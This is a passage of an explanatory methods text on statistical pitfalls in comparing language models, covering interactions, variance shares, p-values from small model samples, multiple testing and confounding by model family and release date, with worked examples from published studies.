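The choice of scale matters most when scores approach 100%. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.1% in English and 31.9% in Marathi, a gap of 60 points. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 97.5% and 80.2%, a gap of 17 points. The gap shrank by 71% in points, but by only 30% in logits (from 3.2 to 2.3). English had almost no room to improve, so much of the narrowing in points would have happened whenever Marathi improved.

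Logits reduce this problem but do not remove it. Near the ceiling, scores depend on a few remaining errors, and some of those may have little to do with ability. In the multilingual data, which has a score for each model version in each language, 25% of scores are above 90%. The regression also has a negative interaction between model size and web pages, meaning that the gap between languages with much and little web text is smaller for larger models. To check whether the ceiling produced this result, the researchers refitted the regression without the versions that did best in English.

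| Coefficient (logits) | All 46 versions | 29 below 95% in English | 20 below 90% in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.32 |
| Web pages | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Size × web pages | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.19 |

The interaction shrinks but remains significant. The researchers conclude that the ceiling accounts for a quarter to a third of the original estimate and that the rest is real.

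The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Its models still range from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, but only three of the 20 versions have more than 9 billion. The largest, Apertus 70B, scored 23% in English and 58.5% on average in the other languages. A large model that does worst in the language with the most web text pushes the interaction in the reported direction. Refitting without Apertus would show how much of the result depends on it.

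The cutoff also keeps a large model only if it did badly for its size, which probably helps explain the drop in the size coefficient. Dropping individual scores above 90% would create a similar bias, as the paper points out.

### A coefficient next to an interaction

When two features interact, the coefficient of each gives its effect only where the other is zero, as in the *INCLUDE-2.0* regression. In the multilingual regression, the coefficient of 0.67 for reasoning is its effect at the average log size, about 7 billion parameters. Because the interaction with size is −0.34, the effect of reasoning is 1.01 at 1.9 billion parameters and 0.33 at 25 billion. The effect of size is 1.77 with reasoning off and 1.42 with reasoning on.

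The coefficient can even change sign. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, studied how instruction tuning affects the variety of a model's answers. They compared the base and tuned versions of three models on four kinds of task, with 100 prompts per task and 100 answers per prompt. Leaving out the terms for task, answer length, prompt and model family, their regression is

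$$\text{logit}(D) = \alpha + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 R T$$

- D is semantic diversity, the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt.
- R is the entropy rate, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. It is standardised, so zero is the average over the whole sample.
- T is 0 for a base model and 1 for a tuned one.

Cheng and colleagues calculated the entropy rate from the 100 most likely next tokens, then repeated the analysis with 5,000.

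| Coefficient | 100 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate (β₁) | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Tuning (β₂) | −0.33 (p = 0.0002) | −0.18 (p = 0.074) |
| Entropy rate × tuning (β₃) | 1.32 | 1.50 |

The estimated effect of tuning on diversity in that column is −0.18 + 1.50R. It is −1.68 when the entropy rate is one standard deviation below average, zero when it is slightly above average, and +1.32 when it is one standard deviation above. The −0.18 and its p-value of 0.074 apply only at the average entropy rate, so they don't show that tuning has no clear effect in general. If the researchers had set the zero point of R one standard deviation higher, the tuning coefficient would have been +1.32, although the regression would make exactly the same predictions.

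The average entropy rate is also an unusual point at which to compare these models, because tuned models are much less uncertain about the next token than base models. Only one of the 12 combinations of a tuned model and a task has an above-average entropy rate, compared with ten of the 12 for base models. The coefficient of −0.18 therefore compares unusually uncertain tuned models with unusually predictable base ones. It also applies at only one answer length, because tuning interacts with length too. If the length curves are coded in the usual way, the coefficient applies to the longest answers.

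The paper's main claim is that tuning nearly triples the slope of diversity on entropy rate, from 0.69 to 2.01. When the prompts included five worked examples, the ratio between the slopes rose to 5.2, but the slopes were only 0.12 and 0.60, and a ratio can be large just because the starting slope is small.

### Shares of variance and SHAP values

A mixed-effects regression separates variation into several kinds, so an R² is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it refers to. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, the language features account for 92% of the variation between languages in average difficulty, but only 23% of the variation in how well particular models do in particular languages.

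Some studies divide R² among the features with the Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which features enter the regression, as De Marez and colleagues did. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, training compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, across 809 models, and for 45% among the 122 models from major developers. The developer accounts for 14% to 34%, depending on the sample.

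The paper also attributes 88% of GPT-4.5's predicted score to compute. This is compatible with the 32%, which is a share of the variation between models.

When features are correlated, each feature's share depends heavily on which other features are in the regression. Suppose log size has a correlation of 0.6 with the score, log training tokens has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. A regression on both features has an R² of 0.361.

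| | Size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R² added when entered first | 0.360 | 0.250 |
| R² added when entered second | 0.111 | 0.001 |
| Shapley share of the total | 65% | 35% |
| Standardised coefficient | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Tokens receive a third of the credit although they add almost nothing once size is known. If the researcher adds the number of layers, and it nearly duplicates size, the share for size falls from 65% to 38% because the two features split the credit. The predictions stay the same because the new feature adds no information.

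Even when features are uncorrelated, the share of variance a feature accounts for depends on how much that feature varies in the sample. Suppose that tuning raises every model's score by 10 points and that everything else contributes a variance of 75 squared points. Tuning accounts for 25% of the variance if half of the models are tuned, but only 6% if 5% of them are, although its effect on each tuned model is the same.

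A SHAP value, the kind of Shapley value that Liu and colleagues used, is how many points a feature moves one model's predicted score away from the average prediction. In the invented example with six models, the average prediction is 35% and the prediction for model E, which has 100 billion parameters, is 25%, so size has a SHAP value of −10 points. Importance charts usually ignore the signs of the SHAP values and show their average across models, which is 6.7 points here. If the sample had only the four smaller models, the same line would give an average of 5 points.

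SHAP values describe how the fitted regression makes its predictions. When model size and training tokens rise together, one set of decision trees may rely mostly on size and another mostly on tokens, with almost equal accuracy but different SHAP values. SHAP values also depend on how widely a feature varies in the sample. Code ranked high in the analysis by Liu and colleagues partly because its share of the training data ran from 0 to 100% in their sample, a much wider range than it would have among ordinary general-purpose models.

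## How should the significance levels be read?

A p-value refers to imagined repetitions of the study in which the feature makes no difference. Its meaning depends on what changes between repetitions. The repetitions could use new questions with the same models, or new models.

### New questions or new models

*MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, keeps its six models fixed and resamples only the questions, in 489 groups that each share a source. Its intervals therefore give no information about other models.

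*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems, made by changing names and numbers. The benchmark's developers had found lower scores on the variants across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models separately, using a regression with a random intercept for each original problem, and resampled the 100 problems 2,000 times. The change in score was significant for eight models. Each p-value supports inference about how one model would perform on new problems. A claim about language models in general needs a different test, which uses one score difference per model and resamples the models.

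| What the test redraws | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|
| Questions | The result would hold for new questions put to these models |
| Models or whole families | The result would hold for new models answering these questions |
| Both | The result would hold for new models and new questions |
| Random seeds, as in Liu and colleagues' tests | The result would hold for new random splits of the same data |

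The conclusion can depend on whether a result is tested for new questions or for new models. De Marez and colleagues found an overall benefit of tuning that was distinguishable from zero for new questions but not for new pairs of models. In a mixed-effects regression, the random terms determine which of these the p-value concerns. Without a random intercept for each model, the p-value for model size mostly concerns new questions.

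Questions can also be grouped, for example by language. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) resamples the languages as well as the scores within each one, and warns that ignoring variation between languages can make too many differences between models look significant.

### Is there a population of models?

Resampling the models treats them as a random sample, but researchers choose models that are public, well known and cheap enough to run. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, argue that p-values from such convenience samples are essentially uninterpretable unless the researcher can correct for the selection. When that isn't possible, they recommend describing the data without p-values.

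They also see no use for p-values when the data cover the whole population. For a simple random sample of n members from a population of N, the standard error of an average is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), so it halves when the sample covers 75% of the population and reaches zero at 100%. If a study tests every open model of some kind and makes claims only about those models, the difference between two group averages is exact apart from the noise in the models' answers.

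The other position is that the tested models come from a hypothetical population, which includes models that developers could have released or will release soon. Readers debated this idea under a blog post by Gelman (2012), *What do statistical p-values mean when the sample = the population?* One reader thought that someone who knows both numbers should just compare them. Others replied that researchers usually care about the process that produced the data, which will produce more. Elliott and Valliant's *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* describes modelling such a "superpopulation" as one option when a sample isn't random.

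Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, object that researchers define this population circularly, as whatever population the sample would be a random sample of. "Inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary," they write. They also use simulations to show how much standard errors depend on the cases being independent. In one, a probation officer is more likely to cite someone for a violation after citing the previous person. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038 for the citation rate, but the correct value is 0.058. When the officer instead relies on a similar case among the last four, the correct value is 0.062 and the dependence is hard to detect. Undisclosed distillation could create similar hidden dependence in a sample of language models, making the usual standard errors too small.

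Hirschauer and colleagues accept that a hypothetical population can make sense if the process stays roughly stable over a period the researcher specifies. For language models that period is probably short, because training methods change quickly. A regression on base models from 2023 and 2024 might support a claim about similar base models from the following year, but it would hardly support one about the reasoning models of 2026. When there are very few independent models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends limiting claims to the tested models and generalising over questions instead, since researchers can sample questions from a defined population.

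When a regression covers dozens of models from many families, a p-value is a useful check on whether unrecorded differences between the models could easily have produced the observed pattern. It seems less useful with only five or six models. The p-value doesn't account for how the researchers chose the models.

### Six models and a p-value of 0.002

*SycoPhantasy* had six small models rate how well 173,810 portraits matched written descriptions of fantasy characters. A rating counted as sycophantic if it was at least 70 out of 100 but the model's explanation mentioned less than 30% of the described details, weighted by how distinctive they were.

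| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Sycophantic ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | LiquidAI | 0.45 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-3 | Google DeepMind | 4 | 11.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Microsoft | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | Alibaba | 7 | 10.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | University of Washington and Microsoft | 7 | 6.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | OpenBMB | 8 | 8.5 |

The correlation between log size and the sycophancy rate is −0.963. The test statistic is

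$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{M-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{-0.963 \times 2}{0.27} \approx -7.1$$

where M is the number of models. With four degrees of freedom, this gives p = 0.002. The number of portraits doesn't appear in the formula. If the six models are independent, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.996 to −0.69, so the relation could be nearly perfect or merely strong.

From their names, no two of the six models appear to belong to the same family, although Microsoft helped develop two of them. Some could still share a lineage, because developers often build image-reading models on top of an existing language model. If two of the six were so alike that they counted as one, the interval would extend to about −0.54.

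A more serious problem is that the result depends heavily on LFM2-VL, which is about a ninth the size of the next smallest model and accounts for 77% of the variance in log size. Without it, the correlation is −0.71 and p is 0.18. The data show that one very small model gave many more unjustified high ratings than the others, but they are weak evidence of a trend between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

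The paper also correlates size with a second measure, the rating (on a scale from 0 to 1) minus the share of details mentioned as present plus the share mentioned as missing. This correlation is −0.74 (p = 0.09). The abstract gives only the first correlation.

### The smallest p-value a small sample can give

A **permutation test** does not assume that deviations from the line follow a normal distribution. It reassigns the feature to the models in every possible way and counts how often the result is at least as strong as the observed one. Six sizes can be assigned to six models in 720 ways, and 10 of these give a correlation at least as strong as −0.963. The p-value is therefore 10/720, or 0.014, about seven times the published figure.

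Two of the six models have the same size, so swapping them changes nothing, and the permutation p-value can't be lower than 2/720, or about 0.003. The published p-value of 0.002 is below this minimum because it assumes a normal distribution, and six models are too few to check that assumption.

For a comparison of matched pairs, such as base models and their tuned versions, the permutation test switches the labels within each pair. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. If tuning helped in all five, the observed arrangement and its exact opposite would be equally extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. For a feature that is constant within families, the test shuffles its values between whole families.

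| Comparison | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five matched pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| Six matched pairs | 64 | 0.031 |
| Feature in one of six families | 6 | 0.17 |
| Feature in three of six families | 20 | 0.10 |
| Feature in four of eight families | 70 | 0.029 |

Asking each model more questions can't lower these limits. De Marez and colleagues' 23 matched pairs come from at most six families, so a test that switches the labels for a whole family at a time could not give a p-value below 0.031.

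Resampling has a similar limit. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compares three languages, which leaves about one degree of freedom for testing a feature of the language. The paper sensibly reports a bootstrap over whole language groups alongside the ordinary p-value, which overstates confidence. But three groups allow only ten different resamples, however many the software draws.

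### How much would random predictors explain?

If k predictors have no relation to the outcome, the expected share of variation explained in an ordinary regression on n observations is

$$E(R^2) = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combines 12 estimates of how persuasive models are compared with people, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was close to zero. The researchers then tested whether the model used, the conversation format and the subject area explained why the estimates varied. None of the three was significant when tested alone (p = .60, .53 and .34, respectively). The regression on all three together had an R² of 82%, and all five of its coefficients were significant.

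With five predictors and 12 observations, the R² expected by chance is 5/11, or 45%, as in the earlier example with 12 models. But the 12 estimates aren't independent, because five of the seven studies supplied two each. Each study also has a different combination of model, format and subject, so the regression fits six coefficients, including the intercept, to only seven combinations. If the study is the unit, the R² expected by chance is 5/6, or 83%, about the same as the published figure. This comparison is rough, because the meta-analysis reports a reduction in the estimated variance between studies rather than an ordinary R².

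The coefficients are unstable too. The estimated disadvantage of a single message compared with a conversation grew from 0.05 to 0.49 standard deviations when the other features were added to the regression. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, in one study of political conversations and one of written health stories. The coefficient for format therefore depends mostly on the difference between those two studies, adjusted for subject area. The researchers warn that "the observed drop in residual heterogeneity may therefore reflect overfitting".

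### Significant effects are often too large

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, point out that in a small, noisy study only unusually large estimates reach significance. If the true effect equals one standard error, an estimate must be about twice that size to be significant. The probability of this, called the study's **power**, is 17%. The significant estimates average about 2.5 times the true effect.

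| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average significant estimate, relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 times |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times |

In the earlier example with 12 models, where the standard error was 2.6 points, an estimate needs to be at least 5.9 points to be significant. If the true effect is 2.6 points, every significant estimate is more than double that. Researchers who publish only significant results will therefore publish exaggerated effects, and larger follow-up studies will tend to find smaller ones.

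To apply this to a published result, the reader needs a plausible effect size from other evidence. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study which found that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter (p = .015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant estimate from that study would be about eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

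Most model features have no comparable earlier research, so the correction factor is a guess. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, writes that Gelman has since said he would not use the method in practice and values these calculations mainly for their rhetorical force. The calculations are still a good reason to distrust a large effect from a small sample of models.

### Many features and many outcomes

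A study that tests ten features on six benchmarks runs 60 tests. If none of the features matter, about three tests will be significant at the 5% level by chance. If the tests are also independent, there is a 95% chance of at least one false positive. Researchers can correct for this in several ways. Suppose five tests give the p-values in the first column.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
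|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.03 |
| 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, four results are significant. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which leaves one significant result. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value, relaxes the threshold at each step and stops at the first p-value that misses it, which leaves two. Both methods limit the chance of any false positive to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest p-value that is below its own threshold, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant, which leaves three. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, so it suits a broad search.

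Results from small samples may be unable to pass any of these corrections. The lowest p-value six matched pairs can give is 0.031, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.025 for just two features.

The number of comparisons between individual models grows even faster, since six models form 15 pairs. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, reanalyses a public ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant after correction.

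The number of tests in a paper can also understate the number of analyses that the researchers could have run. They may try parameter count with and without a logarithm, drop an odd model, or change the threshold for a sycophantic answer. If they choose among these options after seeing the results, the p-value no longer has its stated meaning, even if they run only one test. Długosz and colleagues disclose a choice of this kind. They switched to the bootstrap after some regressions failed to converge and reviewers asked for further checks. They report both sets of results, so readers can see that the first method found significant changes in two more models than the bootstrap did.

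The workflow for psychology research recommends naming a small set of main tests in advance and applying Holm's method to them. For a limited set of exploratory tests, it suggests the Benjamini–Hochberg method. For an open-ended search, it recommends reporting estimates and intervals without claiming significance.

### When a result is not significant

A large p-value doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth make this point in an abstract quoted by Gelman (2017) and advise readers to look at the estimate and its confidence interval instead. In the 12-model example, an estimate of 3 points per tenfold increase in size would have a p-value of 0.28 and a confidence interval from −2.9 to 8.9, which includes both zero and an effect nearly three times the estimate.

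If a paper omits the confidence interval, readers can often approximate it from the estimate and p-value. *WUGNECTIVES* reported an effect of instruction tuning on accuracy of −0.004 (p = .826). This p-value puts the estimate about 0.22 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is roughly 0.018 and the interval runs from about −4 to +3 percentage points. That range rules out a large average effect on those questions but not a moderate one. To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers should state the smallest effect that would matter and show that the whole interval is closer to zero than that.

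Długosz and colleagues conclude from their 12 non-significant results that the drop on GSM-Symbolic is much less common than the original study implied. Those results are weaker evidence than they seem, because there are only 100 original problems. If a model solves 80% of them, its score has a standard error of 4 points, or about 3 if differences in difficulty between the problems account for half of the variance. Even with the smaller error, a true drop of 3 points would reach significance less than a fifth of the time. The 12 results are therefore compatible with a modest drop in every model, as well as with no drop.

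A significant result for one model and a non-significant result for another don't show that the models differ. Suppose one model drops by 5 points and another by 4, each with a standard error of 2.4. Only the first drop is significant. If the errors are independent, the difference between the drops is 1 point with a standard error of 3.4, so there is no evidence that the models differ. The same caution applies when a result loses significance after an adjustment, as happened in four of Długosz and colleagues' eight significant cases when they allowed for the larger numbers in the variants. The estimate may have shrunk, or its interval may have widened, so readers need to see the estimate and interval from before and after the adjustment.

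### What a paper should report

A reader can judge a significance level if the paper gives the following information:

- the population the claim is about, including the kinds of models and the period, and how the researchers chose the sample
- the number of models, families and known shared base models, as well as the number of responses
- the full regression formula, what any bootstrap redraws, and how the researchers calculated the degrees of freedom
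- each estimate with its interval, in a unit such as percentage points per tenfold increase in size, whether or not it is significant
- how the main result changes when the researchers leave out each model or family in turn
- every feature, outcome and prompt they tried, which tests they planned in advance, and how they corrected for the number of tests

The abstract of *SycoPhantasy* could have reported that the correlation with model size was −0.96 across six models, −0.71 without the smallest one, and −0.74 on the second measure.

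## When can a model feature be called a cause?

A coefficient describes how scores differ between models that differ in a feature. Calling the feature a cause is a stronger claim, that the score would change if a developer changed only that feature. Developers rarely release two models that differ in only one way.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists the size, training date and token count of 56 base models. The median size is 7 billion parameters for both the 20 models trained in 2024 and the 36 older ones. But the newer models trained on a median of 2.8 trillion tokens, compared with 1.0 trillion for the older ones.

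From late 2023, developers also changed the content of their pretraining data. The Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo developers added instruction data. The StableLM 2 developers rewrote some of their text to resemble question answering, and the Gemma and Llama 3 developers tested candidate data mixes on benchmarks before choosing one. Many developers also did more post-training over the same period. A coefficient for any one of these changes can therefore include the effects of the others.

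### Confounders, mediators and selection

It helps to draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Release date has arrows to training tokens, data quality and post-training, and each of those has an arrow to the score. The developer's budget has arrows to model size and to data quality.

A **confounder** is a common cause of the feature and the score. Budget confounds the effect of model size, because rich developers can afford both larger models and better data. Adjusting for a confounder removes the bias it causes, but outsiders can rarely measure a developer's budget or data quality.

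A **mediator** lies on the path from the feature to the score. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political messages, task completion may be a mediator between size and persuasion. If so, adjusting for it removes part of the effect of size, and the smaller coefficient that results is not evidence that size doesn't matter.

**Selection** occurs when the score affects which models enter the sample. Suppose a new design has no effect on scores, and scores for models of a given size have a standard deviation of 5 points. Developers release every model with the standard design, but release models with the new one only if they score above average. The released models with the new design will then score 4 points higher on average than the others. Adding control variables can't correct this, because the low-scoring models with the new design are missing from the data.

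Whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder can depend on the question. If newer models have been trained more on benchmark-like tasks, this training mediates the effect of release date on scores. The same training is a confounder when the question is whether one model family has better underlying abilities than another.

### A reversal with two families

Here are two invented families. Size is again the base-10 logarithm of billions of parameters.

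| Family | Log sizes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 1, 1.5, 2 | 40, 45, 50 |
| Newer | 0, 0.5, 1 | 50, 55, 60 |

Within each family, a tenfold increase in size goes with a score 10 points higher, but a single line fitted through all six models has a slope of −2. The newer family has smaller models and higher scores, so the line between the two family averages, (1.5, 45) and (0.5, 55), has a slope of −10. The pooled slope is an average of the within-family and between-family slopes, weighted by their shares of the variation in log size. Here 40% of that variation is within families and 60% is between them, so the pooled slope is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2.

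Real families can differ in this way too. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Llama 3 8B closely matches the older Llama 2 70B in performance. The two used similar pretraining compute, but the smaller model trained on 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion.

A family indicator recovers the +10. The regression becomes

$$\text{score} = 30 + 10\,x + 20\,\text{new}$$

where "new" is 1 for the newer family and 0 for the older one. The constant gap of 20 points between the families no longer affects the slope. Another way is to split size into the family's mean and each model's deviation from it:

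$$\text{score} = 60 + 10\,(x - \bar{x}_f) - 10\,\bar{x}_f$$

The first slope compares models within families, and the second compares family averages. This version has the advantage of showing both slopes. A large difference between them is a warning that families differ in something related to size.

A random family intercept alone gives a compromise, because it assumes that family deviations are unrelated to the features in the regression. In this example they are strongly related, since the family with the larger models has the lower line. If scores varied around their family's line with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected size coefficient would be 7.9 with an estimated standard deviation between families of 10 points, and 4.5 with one of 5 points. The bias shrinks as families contribute more models, but many families in published samples have only two or three. Adding the family's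 mean size as a second predictor removes the bias, and the random intercept can stay in the regression.

If a feature never varies within a family, neither adding a family indicator nor splitting the feature into its family mean and each model's deviation from that mean helps, because the deviation is zero for every model. In the example, the newer family's 20-point advantage could come from its tokenizer, its data or anything else that differs between the two families. Including the tokenizer as a family-level predictor would produce a coefficient, but those other differences could still confound it.

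The within-family slope isn't automatically causal either. Gemma 7B was trained on twice as many tokens as Gemma 2B, so comparing the two mixes the effects of size and tokens. The +10 slope is still the better guide to what would happen if a developer scaled up an existing recipe, but the −2 slope is better for guessing a model's score in this sample from its size alone.

### Separating parameters from tokens

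When two features rise and fall together, a regression has little information about what each does alone. This is called **collinearity**. With two features, it multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

where r is the correlation between them. The correlation of 0.8 in the earlier example with 12 models raised the standard error by two thirds, and one of 0.95 would more than triple it. Collinearity doesn't bias the coefficients, but they can swing widely when a few models enter or leave the sample.

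Across the 56 models listed by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, log parameters and log tokens have a correlation of only about 0.27, which raises the standard errors of their coefficients by 4%. Adding family indicators creates a different problem, because the coefficients are then estimated only from variation within families. If we group the models by name and generation, half of the variation in log size is within families, but less than 3% of the variation in log tokens is. Of the 16 families with more than one model, eight used the same number of tokens for every size, and in seven the larger models trained on more tokens. In the remaining family, Qwen 2, the smallest model trained on 12 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 7 trillion.

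A researcher therefore has to estimate the effect of tokens either by comparing families, which is open to confounding, or by comparing models within families, which leaves almost no data. Training new models avoids this choice. *EvoLM* (2025) describes models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 320 billion tokens each. With few tokens, smaller models could do better than larger ones after post-training, so the effect of size depended on the amount of data. A regression with separate terms for size and tokens but no interaction term would not capture this.

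### Are newer models better at equal compute?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided their 56 models into those trained before and after November 2023, and fitted

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. Below the threshold c_e, models score at chance. N is 1 for newer models, so θ is their accuracy advantage at equal compute. The standard errors allow for similarities among models in the same family. At equal compute, newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

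The researchers suspected that newer models had trained more on the test task, meaning material that resembles the benchmark's tasks without including its questions. To equalise this exposure, they fine-tuned every model on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. They later tested the fine-tuned models on harder benchmarks too.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead (points) | Size of the gap after equal fine-tuning |
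|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU Pro (ten answer options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The remaining gaps are significant only for MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data suited those two benchmarks less well. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options per question, as in most of the fine-tuning data, its gap was no longer significant.

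They also created the gap deliberately by fine-tuning only the older models on the task data. This raised those models' scores by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the difference again.

Much of the newer models' apparent progress on MMLU was skill at multiple-choice questions. The best evidence for this comes from changing the test format. MMLU usually lists four options, and the model answers with a letter. When the researchers instead measured which full answer the model gave the highest probability, the newer models no longer had a clear lead. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use this second format, and the newer models had no clear lead on them until the researchers switched to lettered options, which produced a lead of 11 to 12 points.

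GSM8K is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach mathematics as well as the format of the test. If newer models had learned more mathematics in pretraining, the fine-tuning could hide that difference by helping older models catch up. Equal scores after fine-tuning show that the older models could reach the same level with little extra training, but not that they already had the ability.

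The paper's causal diagram has arrows from release date to compute, test-task training and accuracy. The path through test-task training accounts for 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The estimated direct effect of release date is −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. The data are therefore still compatible with a direct effect of up to about 6 points on GSM8K. The calculation assumes that fine-tuning brought every model to the same level of test-task training and works much like exposure during pretraining.

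Some experimental evidence supports the second assumption. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that models trained on data chosen to match a set of benchmarks reached the same scores as models trained on a strong existing dataset, with 55% of the compute. Matching the data to a single benchmark often lowered scores on others.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) later studied tuned models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, usually three months later, up to March 2025. The curve held on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MuSR, but newer models kept exceeding it on MATH Level 5. Hard mathematics is thus the only area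 where the results of both studies clearly allow for progress at equal compute. But the second study could easily miss slow progress, because it compares neighbouring periods. Its compute figures also leave out post-training, and some of the newer models are fine-tuned versions of old base models.

### Matched pairs and equal fine-tuning

In matched pairs like those of De Marez and colleagues, the two models have the same size, architecture and pretraining data, so the difference in their scores measures the effect of the developer's whole tuning package on that base model. These packages differ between developers, and comparing the pairs can't identify which part of a package matters.

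The prompt can also favour one member of a pair. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave models abstract patterns to complete, always without the chat format used in instruction tuning. Tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model may have got worse at the task, or it may have depended more on the missing format. Running both models in both formats would help distinguish these explanations.

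Applying the same fine-tuning to every base model avoids the differences between developers' own fine-tuning. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, using each benchmark's own training data. The average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A regression on these scores should therefore depend less on the choice of benchmark. However, the researchers had excluded six benchmarks with problems during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models, so the method may work less well in general.

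The same fine-tuning doesn't suit every model. In the study of newer and older models, the standard settings made Qwen 2 and four other recent models worse, and the researchers had to lower the learning rate for those five, which controls how strongly each example changes the model. The choice of data matters even more. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on a set of 500 problems varied by more than 16 points.

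Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a reward. Training starts with one solved example, then continues on the benchmark's own questions and rewards the answer that the model gives most often. Before this training, the reported scores of tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27 points above their base model's. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, though models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers kept an advantage.

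Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. But several of the tuned models had already gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the procedure gives the base model a version of the training whose effect is being tested. The result is good evidence that the gains are easy to reproduce, but weaker evidence that the original training taught the models nothing useful.

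### Checkpoints from successive training stages

A few developers publish a checkpoint, or saved version, after each stage of post-training, which separates the combined changes into smaller steps. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* follows two post-training recipes that train first on example answers and then on preference judgements. At each stage, the researchers measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user asked whether it was sure.

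In the Tülu 3 recipe, the model gave in most often after the first stage and less often after the second. In OLMo 2, the model gave in more often with each stage after the first. A regression with one column for preference training would average the fall and the rise, and might show no effect even though both models changed.

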